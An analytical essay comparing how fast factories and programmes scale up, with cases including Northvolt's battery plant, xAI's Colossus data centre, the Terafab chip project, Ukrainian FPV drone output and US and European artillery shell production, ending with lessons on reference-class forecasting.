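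To make a battery cell, a factory coats thin metal foil with a wet mixture, then dries, presses and cuts it. It assembles the pieces, fills the cell with liquid and slowly charges it for the first time. Cells must then rest for days or weeks before the final tests. The factory may not discover an uneven coating until those tests, and by then it may have made thousands more cells with the same fault.

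Northvolt had few people who had run such a process at scale. It bought much of its equipment from China and depended on Chinese and South Korean technicians to get it working. CATL could send its own staff to Germany to set up a process they already knew, much as TSMC sent 20 people to rescue its plant in Washington State.

Northvolt also took on too much at once. It tried to make its own cathode material, one of the hardest ingredients to make, and to recycle old batteries, while planning more plants in Sweden, Germany and Canada. These projects might have been sensible for an established battery maker, but they used up managers, engineers and money that Northvolt's first plant needed. When Carlsson resigned, he said he should have slowed the expansion earlier.

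Northvolt lost $1.2 billion in 2023. In June 2024 BMW cancelled an order worth €2 billion because the cells were late. Sales of electric cars were also growing more slowly than investors had expected. In September Northvolt cut 1,600 jobs. When it filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States in November, it had about $30 million in cash and $5.8 billion of debt. It went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025.

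Samsung's other businesses had covered the early losses from its chipmaking, but Northvolt had to keep persuading outsiders to fund it. Perhaps it could have fixed the plant with another two years of funding, but by 2024 buyers could get cheap cells from China right away.

### Why ramp-up often takes longer than construction

A company can finish a building faster by hiring more crews to work on different parts of it at once. This works less well during the ramp-up, because engineers often can't see one problem until they have fixed the one before it.

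A production line of 20 machines in a row, with no spare stock between them, runs only when every machine is working. If each machine works 95% of the time and they break down independently, the line runs 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). A plant whose machines all seem to work well can therefore still make about a third of what it should. If each machine works 99% of the time, the line runs 82% of the time. One unreliable machine would also limit the whole line's output, as the battery line in Nevada limited production of the Model 3.

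In *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (2001), Christian Terwiesch and Roger Bohn analyse the choices managers face at this stage. In their model, engineers improve the process by running experiments on machines that could otherwise make products to sell. Suppose a line can make 1,000 units a week but only 40% of them work. Using a fifth of the line for experiments means losing 80 good units a week, or 800 over ten weeks. If the experiments raise the yield to 60%, the full line then makes 200 more good units a week than before, and the company makes up the 800 lost units in four weeks.

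Experiments are worth most at the beginning, because the company benefits from the improvement for longer. But a new product often sells for its highest price then, so lost output also costs the most. Running the line faster doesn't avoid the problem, because in the model a faster line makes more defective units. Terwiesch and Bohn also find that a manager who wrongly thinks improvement comes automatically from making more units will run too few experiments, and the yield will stay low for longer.

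Experiments can also miss real improvements. In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1995), Bohn used yield data from five chip plants to simulate the same controlled experiment in each. Yields varied so much between batches that, in four of the five plants, engineers would have had a more than 20% chance of missing a change that improved yield by three percent. Processing more wafers reduces that risk but takes more time and plant capacity. Engineers learn faster from the same number of experiments when yields vary less.

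Ramp-up is sometimes the shorter stage, as it was on average at new American aircraft plants in the Second World War. It tends to be shorter when a company brings in a process it already runs well elsewhere, as TSMC did in Arizona. Intel has gone further since the 1990s with a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new fab copies the machines, settings and even some of the pipework of the fab that developed the process. Like Stalin's insistence on an exact copy of the B-29, this stops people from making small changes that could cause problems elsewhere.

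### Colossus

A data centre mostly avoids this kind of ramp-up, because the chips have already been tested when they arrive. xAI needed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place to train its models. It used a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, so it already had a 785,000-square-foot building. Musk announced in September 2024 that the system was running and had taken 122 days to build. He said training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. xAI then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days.

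Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a project of this size would normally take four years, including three years of planning. xAI was certainly much faster, but the 122 days cover only the installation. TSMC had made the chips in Taiwan, in fabs that had taken years to build, and Dell and Supermicro had built the servers. Musk could also get some chips early. CNBC reported in June 2024 that he had told Nvidia to send 12,000 H100s intended for Tesla to his other companies first. A few buyers can do this, but it doesn't increase the world's supply of chips.

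Electricity was harder to get than space. The chips and their cooling needed about 150 megawatts, but the site had about 8 at first. The local utility raised this to 50 that summer, and xAI supplied the rest with gas turbines brought in on trailers. It ran them without air pollution permits, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need them. Environmental groups counted as many as 35 turbines in the spring of 2025, and in July the county gave xAI permits for 15. So xAI was fast partly because it started before it had the permits and grid connection that another company might have waited for.

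### Terafab

Colossus relied on existing chip suppliers, but Musk is now trying to make his own chips. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a joint chipmaking project of Tesla and SpaceX, which had bought xAI the month before. Fortune (2026) reported that Terafab would make one type of chip for cars and robots and another for use in space. Musk argued that Samsung, TSMC and Micron couldn't supply as many chips as his companies would need.

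The project has two sites. A research fab at Tesla's factory in Austin is supposed to cost about $3 billion and make a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). The main plant, in Grimes County, Texas, could eventually cover 100 million square feet. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) puts the first phase at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs, and the state is contributing $30 million.

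| | What had happened by early December 2026 | What was still a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Local tax relief approved, 4 votes to 1 | Later phases, for up to $119 billion in total |
| Construction | Site work and first foundations | Finished buildings at either site |
| Machines | Orders for the research fab | Up to 100 EUV machines by 2030 |
| Chips | None from Terafab | Test chip in mid-2027, volume production in late 2028 |

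The local vote went through despite objections about the strain on water and other resources, Forkast reported. In its second-quarter results, Tesla reported progress on construction and equipment purchases for chipmaking. Musk told investors on the earnings call that Tesla had ordered equipment for the research fab, according to a transcript from AllMind AI. By late September, crews had poured concrete foundations at a site in Texas and were clearing more land, according to Jin (2026), *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, which includes photographs.

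Terafab's schedule has changed several times. In April, Shah cited a report that it aimed to start making chips by 2029. In August, Peddie described a faster plan: the research fab would make small batches in late 2026 or early 2027, and the main plant would make its first chips by late 2027. By October, the first test chip was planned for May or June 2027 and volume production for the third or fourth quarter of 2028. Musk put "big error bars" on these dates (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*).

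If volume production begins in the third quarter of 2028, that will be about two years after Texas announced the main site. The average American fab of the 2010s took two and a half years from the start of construction. TSMC's took three and a half, using a process it already knew, whereas Terafab has never made a chip. Peddie reports that Terafab is licensing Intel's newest process, which could help a great deal, but Cherney notes that the companies hadn't explained how they would work together.

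A shortage of lithography machines could delay Terafab even if construction goes well. When an analyst asked in October whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but didn't answer directly. *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026) cites reports that Terafab has told ASML it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, at about $400 million each. Terafab wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, 50 times the original plan for TSMC's first Arizona fab. ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in total in 2025. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reports that demand for its machines will probably exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028. ASML has left nearly all of Terafab's possible orders out of its internal forecasts because it considers the plan too aggressive, according to *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (快科技,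 2026).

For now, Musk's companies rely on other chipmakers. Samsung has begun trial production of Tesla's next AI chip at its plant in Texas, and Tesla has discussed having Intel make the chip if Terafab is late. For training AI, Musk's companies plan to have 13 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, including a cluster of 440,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Terafab's main plant is not due to reach volume production until after that.

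So far construction has been the problem rather than the supply of machines. ASML was due to deliver an EUV machine by the end of 2026, but delivery has slipped to early 2027 because the research line isn't ready, and it could slip much further. 东方财富网's *还是选择阿斯麦？* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that the research fab's main structure won't be finished until the end of 2027, several months after Musk hopes to have a working test chip.

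## Drones and artillery shells for Ukraine

In the four years after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine went from making a few thousand drones a year to making millions. American output of 155 mm artillery shells rose from 14,000 a month to 36,000 over the same period, against a goal of 100,000. Shell output grew far more slowly even though the shell was the older product and had the richer customer.

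### How many drones Ukraine makes

Most of the drones are FPVs ("first-person view"), small craft with four propellers. A pilot steers each one through a video link and usually crashes it into the target. The yearly figures come from different people and measure different things.

| Year | Drones | What the figure is | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | a few thousand | rough estimate of output | |
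| 2023 | about 300,000 | output, according to Ukrainian officials | around 100 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | output, according to President Zelensky | 7 |
| 2025 | 4.5 million | FPVs that the defence ministry planned to buy | 2 |
| 2026 | about 10 million | Zelensky's forecast for the year | 2.2 |

In June, Zelensky forecast that Ukraine would make about 10 million drones in 2026 and said it could double that number, according to Костенко (2026), in *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*. A month later he said Ukraine already made 10 million a year and was aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. An estimate from late November, in РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, put the year's output of FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million, so the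 forecast was probably about right.

Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports ministry figures showing that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the title, and it covers only one buyer. Army units and charities buy drones too, so the agency's deliveries can grow faster than national output.

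Output grew around 100-fold in 2023, mostly because it started from a tiny base. From 2024 to 2026, it doubled about every 11 months, close to the rate for American military aircraft between 1940 and 1944.

### Workshops and bought parts

An FPV consists of a carbon-fibre frame, four electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a few circuit boards. Before the war, hobbyists bought these parts online to build racing drones and shared free software for flying them. Someone with a soldering iron can assemble an FPV in a few hours from about $400 of parts.

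Ukraine could therefore start making drones without building factories. Volunteers assembled drones at home, and the group Victory Drones taught them how in a free online course. Companies rented ordinary workshops and trained new assemblers quickly. In 2023 the government removed import taxes on drone parts and let manufacturers earn up to 25% profit on state contracts. By 2025 Ukraine had about 500 drone makers.

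If one workshop falls behind, the others can keep working, unlike on a production line, where a faulty machine holds up the rest. A single Russian missile also can't destroy much of the industry.

Drone designs changed quickly because Russian jamming kept making them obsolete. Manufacturers could switch to a different radio frequency by buying another radio, and from 2024 some replaced the radio link with an optical fibre that Russia couldn't jam. A drone maker could often change a design by ordering a different part, without the retooling that had slowed Ford's production of B-24s.

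Building drones this quickly made their quality uneven. Soldiers often had to repair drones or change their radios before using them, so the output figures include many that weren't ready to fly. An army can tolerate these defects in a $400 weapon that it will use once.

### A new industry or a redirected one?

Ukraine was assembling more than a million drones a year while still importing most of the motors, batteries and electronics from China. Without those imports, it would have needed factories for these parts before it could make many drones. The Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered its first batch of 1,000 drones with Ukrainian-made components in March 2025, three years into the war, and its suppliers still depended on imported chips and magnets.

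Ten million FPV drones need 40 million motors. China could supply parts in such numbers because its factories already served makers of toys, phones, power tools and electric bicycles. So the fast growth in 2023 and 2024 mainly shows how quickly people can assemble a new product from parts that another country already mass-produces. The workshops, military software and pilot training methods were new, and a Ukrainian parts industry has also been growing.

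This dependence gives China some control over Ukrainian output. China restricted exports of some drones and drone parts in September 2023, and Ukrainian companies have had to buy some components through intermediaries. Russian drone makers compete for the same parts.

Production of larger drones has grown less. In August 2026 Ukraine was making an average of 300 long-range drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). A rate of 300 a day is about 110,000 a year, or roughly 1% of the total. These drones are harder to build because they need engines, bigger airframes and better navigation, but the army also needs far fewer of them, so difficulty isn't the only reason fewer are made.

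### American shells

To make a 155 mm shell, a factory heats a block of steel, forges it into a hollow body, and machines and hardens it. A second plant fills the body with explosive. Each round also needs a fuze and a propellant charge from other plants. Drone makers can tolerate a few bad solder joints, but a crack in a shell or a gap in its filling can make the shell explode inside the gun and kill the crew.

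In the table, the American figures for early 2022 and March 2026 come from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). Army officials gave the figures for the dates in between. The European figures are annual capacity divided by 12, so actual output may have been much lower.

| Date | United States, shells a month | European Union, capacity a month |
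|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 | 25,000 to 33,000 |
| October 2023 | 28,000 | |
| January 2024 | | about 83,000 |
| Autumn 2024 | about 40,000 | |
| End of 2025 | 100,000 (goal for October) | about 167,000 (goal) |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | |

American output doubled in the first 20 months and then grew little. Over the whole period it doubled about every three years, while the Army's plan required it to double about every 15 months. The Army had plenty of money for the expansion, $4.5 billion according to the Polish defence publisher Altair.

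Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) reports that steel shell bodies were the main shortage and that the inspectors called them "the limiting factor". Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) describes the state of each plant in March 2026.

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
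| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The two Pennsylvania plants together made 36,000 shell bodies, the same as the figure for finished American shells, so that figure may leave out the Canadian ones. The drop from 40,000 in 2024 could also be partly due to a difference in counting.

#### The shortcut at Mesquite

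The Army gave General Dynamics the contract for the Mesquite plant in November 2022, without inviting competitors. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes the inspectors, who said the plant failed because the company bought machines designed for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt them to the longer and heavier M795. Army officials knew the process was unproven, but they expected adapting available machines to be faster than waiting for new ones.

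The plant opened in May 2024, after the Army had spent $469 million on it. In March 2026, 40 months after the contract, it still hadn't made a shell body that met the specification, whereas the average new American aircraft plant of the Second World War was in full operation after 31 months. The failure came even though General Dynamics had 20 years of experience making shell bodies at Scranton. Officials at Scranton told the inspectors that the company had been slow with maintenance there too.

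General Dynamics is now spending $200 million of its own money to replace the machines, according to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites. The Army expects 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite instead of 30,000, and another 9,000 from new suppliers by December 2028.

Work on the plants that fill the shells has gone better. A new plant opened in Kansas in April 2026 (U.S. Army, *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*), and another is under way in Arkansas. In August 2025 the Army also awarded $635 million for a new complex at its old plant in Iowa (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. But if Scranton and the Canadian plant reach their targets and the new plans for Mesquite work out, there will be only about 100,000 shell bodies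 a month to fill, and not until the end of 2028.

### European shells

At the start of the war the European Union's arms industry could make 300,000 to 400,000 shells a year, according to *НАТО наростить виробництво артилерійських снарядів до 4 мільйонів на рік* (Абрамович). In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells within 12 months. *Facing failure, Estonia pushes EU ammunition target for Ukraine* (Gosselin-Malo, 2023) reported that by November officials doubted they could do it. In January 2024 the EU's foreign policy chief expected about 524,000 by the deadline, including shells from existing stocks.

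Europe's reported capacity to make shells grew much faster than that of the United States. The European Commission reported a capacity of a million shells a year in January 2024 and aimed for two million by the end of 2025. In July 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the alliance would raise its output to four million.

Figures for actual deliveries are harder to find. Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), which tracks European plants, reports that deliveries are well below the announced figures. The German company Rheinmetall opened a large shell plant at Unterlüß in August 2025, 18 months after breaking ground. The first shells for Ukraine left the plant 11 months later and numbered a few tens of thousands at most, although the plant is supposed to make hundreds of thousands a year.

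Rheinmetall's wider plan has slipped too. In 2025 it aimed to make 1.5 million shells a year by 2027. By October 2026 it had moved the date to 2030, and in November it cut the target to about a million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). Earlier that month it had warned investors in *Anpassung der Gesamtjahreserwartung aufgrund wahrscheinlicher Verzögerungen bei der Beauftragung für das Boxer-Projekt* (2026) that customers would probably be late in accepting batches of artillery ammunition. Shells are of little use until the customer has tested and accepted their batch.

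### Explosives and propellant

Großwald argues that the main limit on shell production in Europe has moved from forging shell bodies to making the chemicals they need. Nitro-Chem in Poland, one of the few large producers of the explosive TNT in NATO, can make about 10,000 tonnes a year. An M795 shell holds almost 11 kilograms, so a year's output would fill about 930,000 shells. The American goal of 1.2 million shells a year would require some 13,000 tonnes if every shell used TNT. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s, and its replacement plant in Kentucky isn't due until 2028.

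Propellant requires nitrocellulose, which manufacturers usually make by treating cotton fibres with nitric acid. Much of the cotton comes from China, so Western shells depend on Chinese supplies, though less directly than Ukrainian drones do. The supply of nitric acid is also vulnerable in Britain, where speciality chemical production has fallen sharply.

A company that wants to make more explosives needs permits and a site far enough from other buildings that an accident won't destroy them, so it can't just rent a workshop. In July 2026 Britain paid 22 companies to study 12 possible sites for at least six factories making explosives, propellants and related products. It wanted construction to start by the end of the year, which Großwald considered a tight schedule given the safety distances and environmental permits. Poland has tried to shorten the process by giving Nitro-Chem a special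 legal status.

Drone makers mostly avoid these rules because they deliver drones without warheads, and other factories or soldiers add the explosives later. The two output figures are therefore less comparable than they look. Ten million drones with a kilogram of explosive each would need as much explosive as Nitro-Chem makes in a year. The German drone company Helsing and the French explosives maker Eurenco are jointly developing a warhead, after waits of 12 to 24 months for explosives and propellants became normal. If drone output keeps doubling, the shortage of explosives could slow it too.

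### Who will buy the shells after the war?

Ukrainian drone makers know the army will use up any delivery within weeks. They can also close a workshop cheaply if orders stop. A company that builds a forge or an explosives plant needs orders for many years, but armies have often stopped buying once they refilled their stocks.

Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, compares four American missiles to explain why production of some rose much faster than that of others after 2022. The government provided money and signed contracts quickly for all four, and the difference came from what it had bought before the war. Production of PAC-3 MSE air defence missiles doubled by 2024 because earlier orders had paid for more capacity and kept suppliers working. Production of Javelin anti-tank missiles, whose line had been barely active, rose by only 14%.

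The Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile, was the worst case. The United States hadn't bought one for 18 years. It ordered new ones in May 2022, within 20 days of receiving the money, but some of the electronic parts were no longer sold and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The manufacturer expected to deliver the first new missiles in mid-2026 at the earliest.

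Four missiles are a small sample, and shells, unlike missiles, have no guidance electronics that can go out of production. The United States was also making shells steadily before the invasion. Mesquite failed despite a firm contract and government money, so weak demand can't explain all of the delay. Weak demand better explains why there was so little spare capacity in 2022.

Demand for shells still changes a lot from year to year. A Czech-led programme that buys shells around the world for Ukraine delivered 1.8 million in 2025, but by May 2026 it had contracts for only about a million for 2026. New orders for Rheinmetall's weapons and ammunition division fell by 6% in the first nine months of 2026, although its backlog grew by 10%. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found in November that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to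 what the armed forces need (Peck (2026), in *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). Without such a plan, a supplier deciding whether to build another forge has to guess how many shells the Army will want in ten years.

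## What set the pace across the cases

The time from the decision to build until the first working product ranged from nine months, for Samsung's first modern memory chip, to about four years, for the Soviet atomic bomb and ASML's EUV prototype. The table gives times in months from the decision, or from the nearest recorded date. "New supplier layers" means layers that the builders had to create, rather than buying from existing suppliers or helping them expand, and the entries are rough judgements. The multiplier excludes any year that began with output below 5% of the level the programme later reached.

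| Case | Starting base | New supplier layers | First unit | Volume | Peak annual multiplier | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft (times for an average new plant) | Growing industry, spare labour | None | 18 | 31 | 3.2 | Machine tools, aluminium, managers |
| Willow Run | Ford's staff, a finished design | None | 19 | about 37 | 3.1 | Design changes, labour turnover |
| US synthetic rubber | German recipe, oil and alcohol plants | One | | about 30 | 3.7 | Butadiene |
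| US atomic bomb | Chemical and engineering companies | Several | 37 | | | Unproven processes |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Strong physics, stolen information | Several | 48 | | | Uranium, graphite |
| Tu-4 | Aircraft industry, three B-29s | Several | 20 | 30–54 | | Electronics, materials |
| Soviet copies of Western chips | Small chip industry | Several | | | | Purity, yield |
| Samsung's 64K chip | Simpler chips, a licensed design | None | 9 | | | Losses when prices fell |
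| ASML's EUV machine | Leading optics and laser companies | Several | about 48 | about 260 | | Power, reliability |
| China's 7-nanometre chips | Older fabs, imported machines | None so far | | | | Lithography |
| Tesla, Shanghai | A car already in production | None | 15 | 37 | | Ramp-up |
| TSMC, Arizona | A process already running in Taiwan | None | 44 or more | 54 | | Permits, skilled installers |
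| Northvolt | New company | One | 42 | Never | | Process know-how |
| Colossus | Empty factory, finished chips | None | | 4 | | Electricity |
| Ukrainian FPV drones | Workshops, Chinese parts | None | | | 2.2 | Imported parts |
| US 155 mm shells | Plants already making shells | None | None at Mesquite after 40 | Not reached | 1.5 | Shell bodies |

Some of the times aren't fully comparable. TSMC's 54 months run to the start of volume production, ASML's 260 run to first commercial use, and the four months for Colossus cover only installation. Rubber has no time to first unit because Time magazine dates the programme's first output to May 1942, two months after the companies agreed on a recipe. Two months is too short to build a chemical plant, so the work must have begun earlier. Liberty ships are missing because the well-known figures for them are for building a single ship, not setting up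 the programme.

### Four explanations

Some countries may have built up fast because they had a lot of industry to convert. The United States had plenty in 1940, and it helped mainly by supplying enough managers, workers and machine shops to run many projects at once. Conversion itself was no quicker, since converting a car engine plant took as long as building a new aircraft engine plant. *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (Potter, 2024) reports that employment at airframe makers alone went from 59,000 in 1940 to 939,000 three years later. It also notes that carmakers knew about mass production, whereas before the war aircraft companies had built each plane largely by hand, at 30 to 40 times the cost of a car per pound. Ukraine's drones fit this explanation worst. Ukraine had almost no drone factories and converted very few others, yet its output doubled about every 11 months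 even after passing two million drones a year.

Missing suppliers explain more of the differences in time to first unit. The projects that had to create several layers of suppliers took 20 to 48 months, while most of those that could buy what they needed took less than 20. Ukraine's drones fit this pattern because China already made the parts. The worst fit is the shell plant at Mesquite, where General Dynamics had steel, money and experience but still failed. TSMC's Arizona fab was also slow, even though TSMC could bring in the same machines and materials it used in Taiwan.

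More precise processes didn't consistently take longer. Samsung is the clearest exception. It made a working memory chip in nine months and was selling chips after 19, while Mesquite failed at forging and machining steel, which requires less precision. Precision seems to matter more after the first unit, when a factory has to repeat the process thousands of times. ASML, for instance, spent far longer getting EUV into commercial use than building the prototype. Precision also matters less to a company that already knows the process, as TSMC's good yields in Arizona suggest.

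Having a working example to buy or copy should also save time, and it did for Samsung and the Tu-4. The strongest exception is Soviet microelectronics, which stayed years behind despite having Western chips to copy for more than two decades. The Soviet atomic bomb also took longer than the American one, even with the stolen information. Samsung had more than an example to copy, since it also licensed a process, bought machines and hired people who had done similar work.

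### How many steps are new

The failures at Mesquite and in the petroleum butadiene programme also both involved a manufacturing process that nobody had proved at full scale. A much larger sample suggests that this matters a great deal. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study for the US Department of Energy, collected confidential data on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America, most of which used some new technology. For 43 of them, it compared output in months 7 to 12 after start-up with the output the plant was designed for.

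The average was 72%, and 22 of the 43 plants fell short of 85%, the usual minimum goal. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, while the others averaged 66%. A "step" here is a stage that changes the material physically or chemically, and it counts as new if nobody has used the technology commercially before. This equation fitted the results best:

output = 85.8 − 9.7 × N + 0.33 × D − 4.1 × W − 17.9 × S

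Output is a percentage of design capacity, and N is the number of new steps. D is the percentage of the heat and material calculations that engineers based on data from earlier plants instead of theory. W is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble they had with waste during development. S is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise. A plant that handles liquids and has average values for D and W (54 and 2) would reach about 95% with no new steps and 66% with three.

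Neither plant size nor the number of familiar steps made a difference. Merrow and colleagues explain that one failed step can stop a whole plant, so the number of risky steps matters more than their share of the total. Size made no difference for chip fabs either. In VerWey's data, fabs designed for at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 to 731 days on average, depending on the region, compared with 682 days for all fabs.

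The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in output, but the researchers chose its variables from a long list to fit these plants, so it would probably predict the output of other plants less well. It also predicts how well plants ran rather than how long they took to build. Northvolt fits it only partly, since other companies already made battery cells commercially and the process was new mainly to Northvolt. In the RAND sample, plants did produce less when their owners were using a technology for the first time, but the number of new steps predicted output much better.

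### Making more of a product and making it for the first time

A multiplier describes how quickly people make more of something they can already make. A forecast for a new product must also include the time it takes to build the first working version. Suppose a factory takes 36 months to reach an output of 1,000 units a year, and its output then doubles every eight months. Five years after the start, it makes 8,000 units a year. A forecaster who assumed that the doubling from 1,000 began immediately would predict about 181,000, about 23 times the actual output.

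The opposite mistake is to treat the jump that follows a first product as a growth rate. PSLC's figures show synthetic rubber output growing 49-fold in 1943. If it had grown 49-fold again in 1944, the country would have made 8.9 million tons, 13 times what it actually made. The 49 is itself uncertain, because PSLC gives output of 3,721 tons for 1942, while ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives 3,271 tons by the middle of that year. Two digits look swapped, so one figure may be a misprint. If output for the whole year was 3,271 tons, it grew 56-fold in 1943.

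Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth before and after six sudden increases in demand. The last column is the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
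| FPV drones, worldwide, since the invasion of Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, since the invasion of Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Their range of 1.4 to 2.2 covers the fighters, tanks and shells, which factories were already making. It leaves out drones and rubber, the one industry that had to be created almost from scratch. The range is therefore reasonable for an established product but a poor guide to a new one. The drone figure also depends on whose output is counted. After the shock, world output grew by a third each year, while Ukraine's grew sevenfold in 2024 alone.

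### Famous projects and ordinary ones

Flyvbjerg's *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021) includes availability bias, the tendency to think that events are more common if they come to mind easily. Several of the recent cases are famous because they were fast, so they may make fast projects seem more common than they are. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the build time of a typical large data centre at one to two years, three to six times as long as Colossus took. Samsung's first memory plant was also built unusually fast.

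Willow Run is famous more for its size than its speed. It took about as long as the average new aircraft plant to make its first bomber, and about six months longer than average to reach full output. So including it doesn't make the wartime record look faster than it was.

People can also remember a successful project as smoother than it was. Field complains that even knowledgeable historians treat American synthetic rubber as an almost effortless miracle. At the end of 1944, with the new plants running, most rubber products still needed some natural rubber, and the country had only 93,650 long tons of it left, 15% of its peak stockpile.

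Data on ordinary projects can correct for this. Flyvbjerg's database has more than 16,000 projects in over 20 fields. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, according to Flyvbjerg and Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). The average cost overrun ranged from 1% for solar power to 238% for nuclear waste storage. On average, nuclear power plants took 65% longer than planned. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that a fifth of the nuclear projects it studied took more than twice as long as planned.

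These figures apply to factories only loosely. Flyvbjerg's 2021 article gives averages for eight kinds of project, including dams, roads and power plants, but not factories. Unlike a road, a factory still has to ramp up after it opens. Overruns also measure the error in a plan, and Flyvbjerg argues that sponsors of big projects often understate costs and schedules to get approval.

An overrun rate is therefore useful for correcting an announced schedule. The closest figure for factories is from the consultancy IPA. *Gas Plant Cost, Schedule Targeting Trails Industry Average* reports that natural gas plants miss their schedules by nearly 30% on average. If a chemical plant with a 24-month schedule did the same, it would take about 31 months. The times in the comparison table are actual times that already include the delays, so they don't need this correction.

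Factory records are better for absolute times. In the RAND sample, defining the project took an average of 14 months, engineering 20, construction 24 and start-up 7. Companies often overlap these stages, but done one after another they would take 65 months, about twice as long as an average new aircraft plant took during the war. Fabs are quicker, taking 38 months from permits and design to production in the United States and 34 in Europe, according to an industry speaker quoted in Semiconductor Digest.

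Ordinary projects have a selection problem too. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Lego* points out that Flyvbjerg includes only completed projects, so abandoned ones don't count. VerWey's sample includes only fabs that reached production by December 2020. A fab begun in 2018 counts if it took two years but not if it took four, which makes the average build time for recent fabs look too short. Northvolt's first plant would count as a success by this standard, because it did start production.

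Breaking a project into repeated parts can make it faster. Flyvbjerg (2023) describes how Tesla planned its Nevada battery factory as 21 blocks, each a small factory, and was making batteries within a year of the announcement. But that was only the time to the first batteries, and in 2017 the factory was delaying production of the Model 3.

### Can you pick any comparison you like?

A sceptic could say that all of this depends on whether one cites Colossus and Ukraine's drones or ASML and Northvolt. According to *Inside outside view*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued for forecasting from similar past cases, known as a reference class. Yudkowsky called the objection "reference class tennis". Epoch AI applies the phrase to biological growth rates. It accepts that fruit flies prove fast doubling is physically possible but considers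 them weak evidence about what an AI could build.

*Multitudinous outside views* takes the objection further, arguing that the right comparison is often obvious only afterwards. In the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the best comparison turned out to be diseases whose spread depends on control measures, but forecasters couldn't easily have known this in advance. A narrower comparison doesn't necessarily help, because it can leave few cases. When Britain's National Infrastructure Commission separated first-of-a-kind nuclear plants from later ones in *Nuclear power reference classes*, it had only five to base its schedule estimates on.

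The best reply is to choose cases by their features before looking at how long they took:

1. Describe the planned project. Has anyone made the product before? Has this builder? Which suppliers are missing, and how many steps are unproven?
2. Fix the start and end points, such as the decision to build and the planned rate of output.
3. List every past case with the same features, including the failures, using only what people knew at the start.
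4. Only then look up the times, and report the whole range.

This makes it harder to pick cases to get a particular answer. *Meta question here*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that things with similar visible features tend to share hidden ones too, and that a simple rule for choosing them leaves less room for self-deception. The cases don't have to be identical. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) argues that rail projects are statistically similar enough to predict one another's overruns, though planners often insist that their own project is unique. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Reference class forecasting* (2023), suggested using several reference classes and thinking harder if they disagree.

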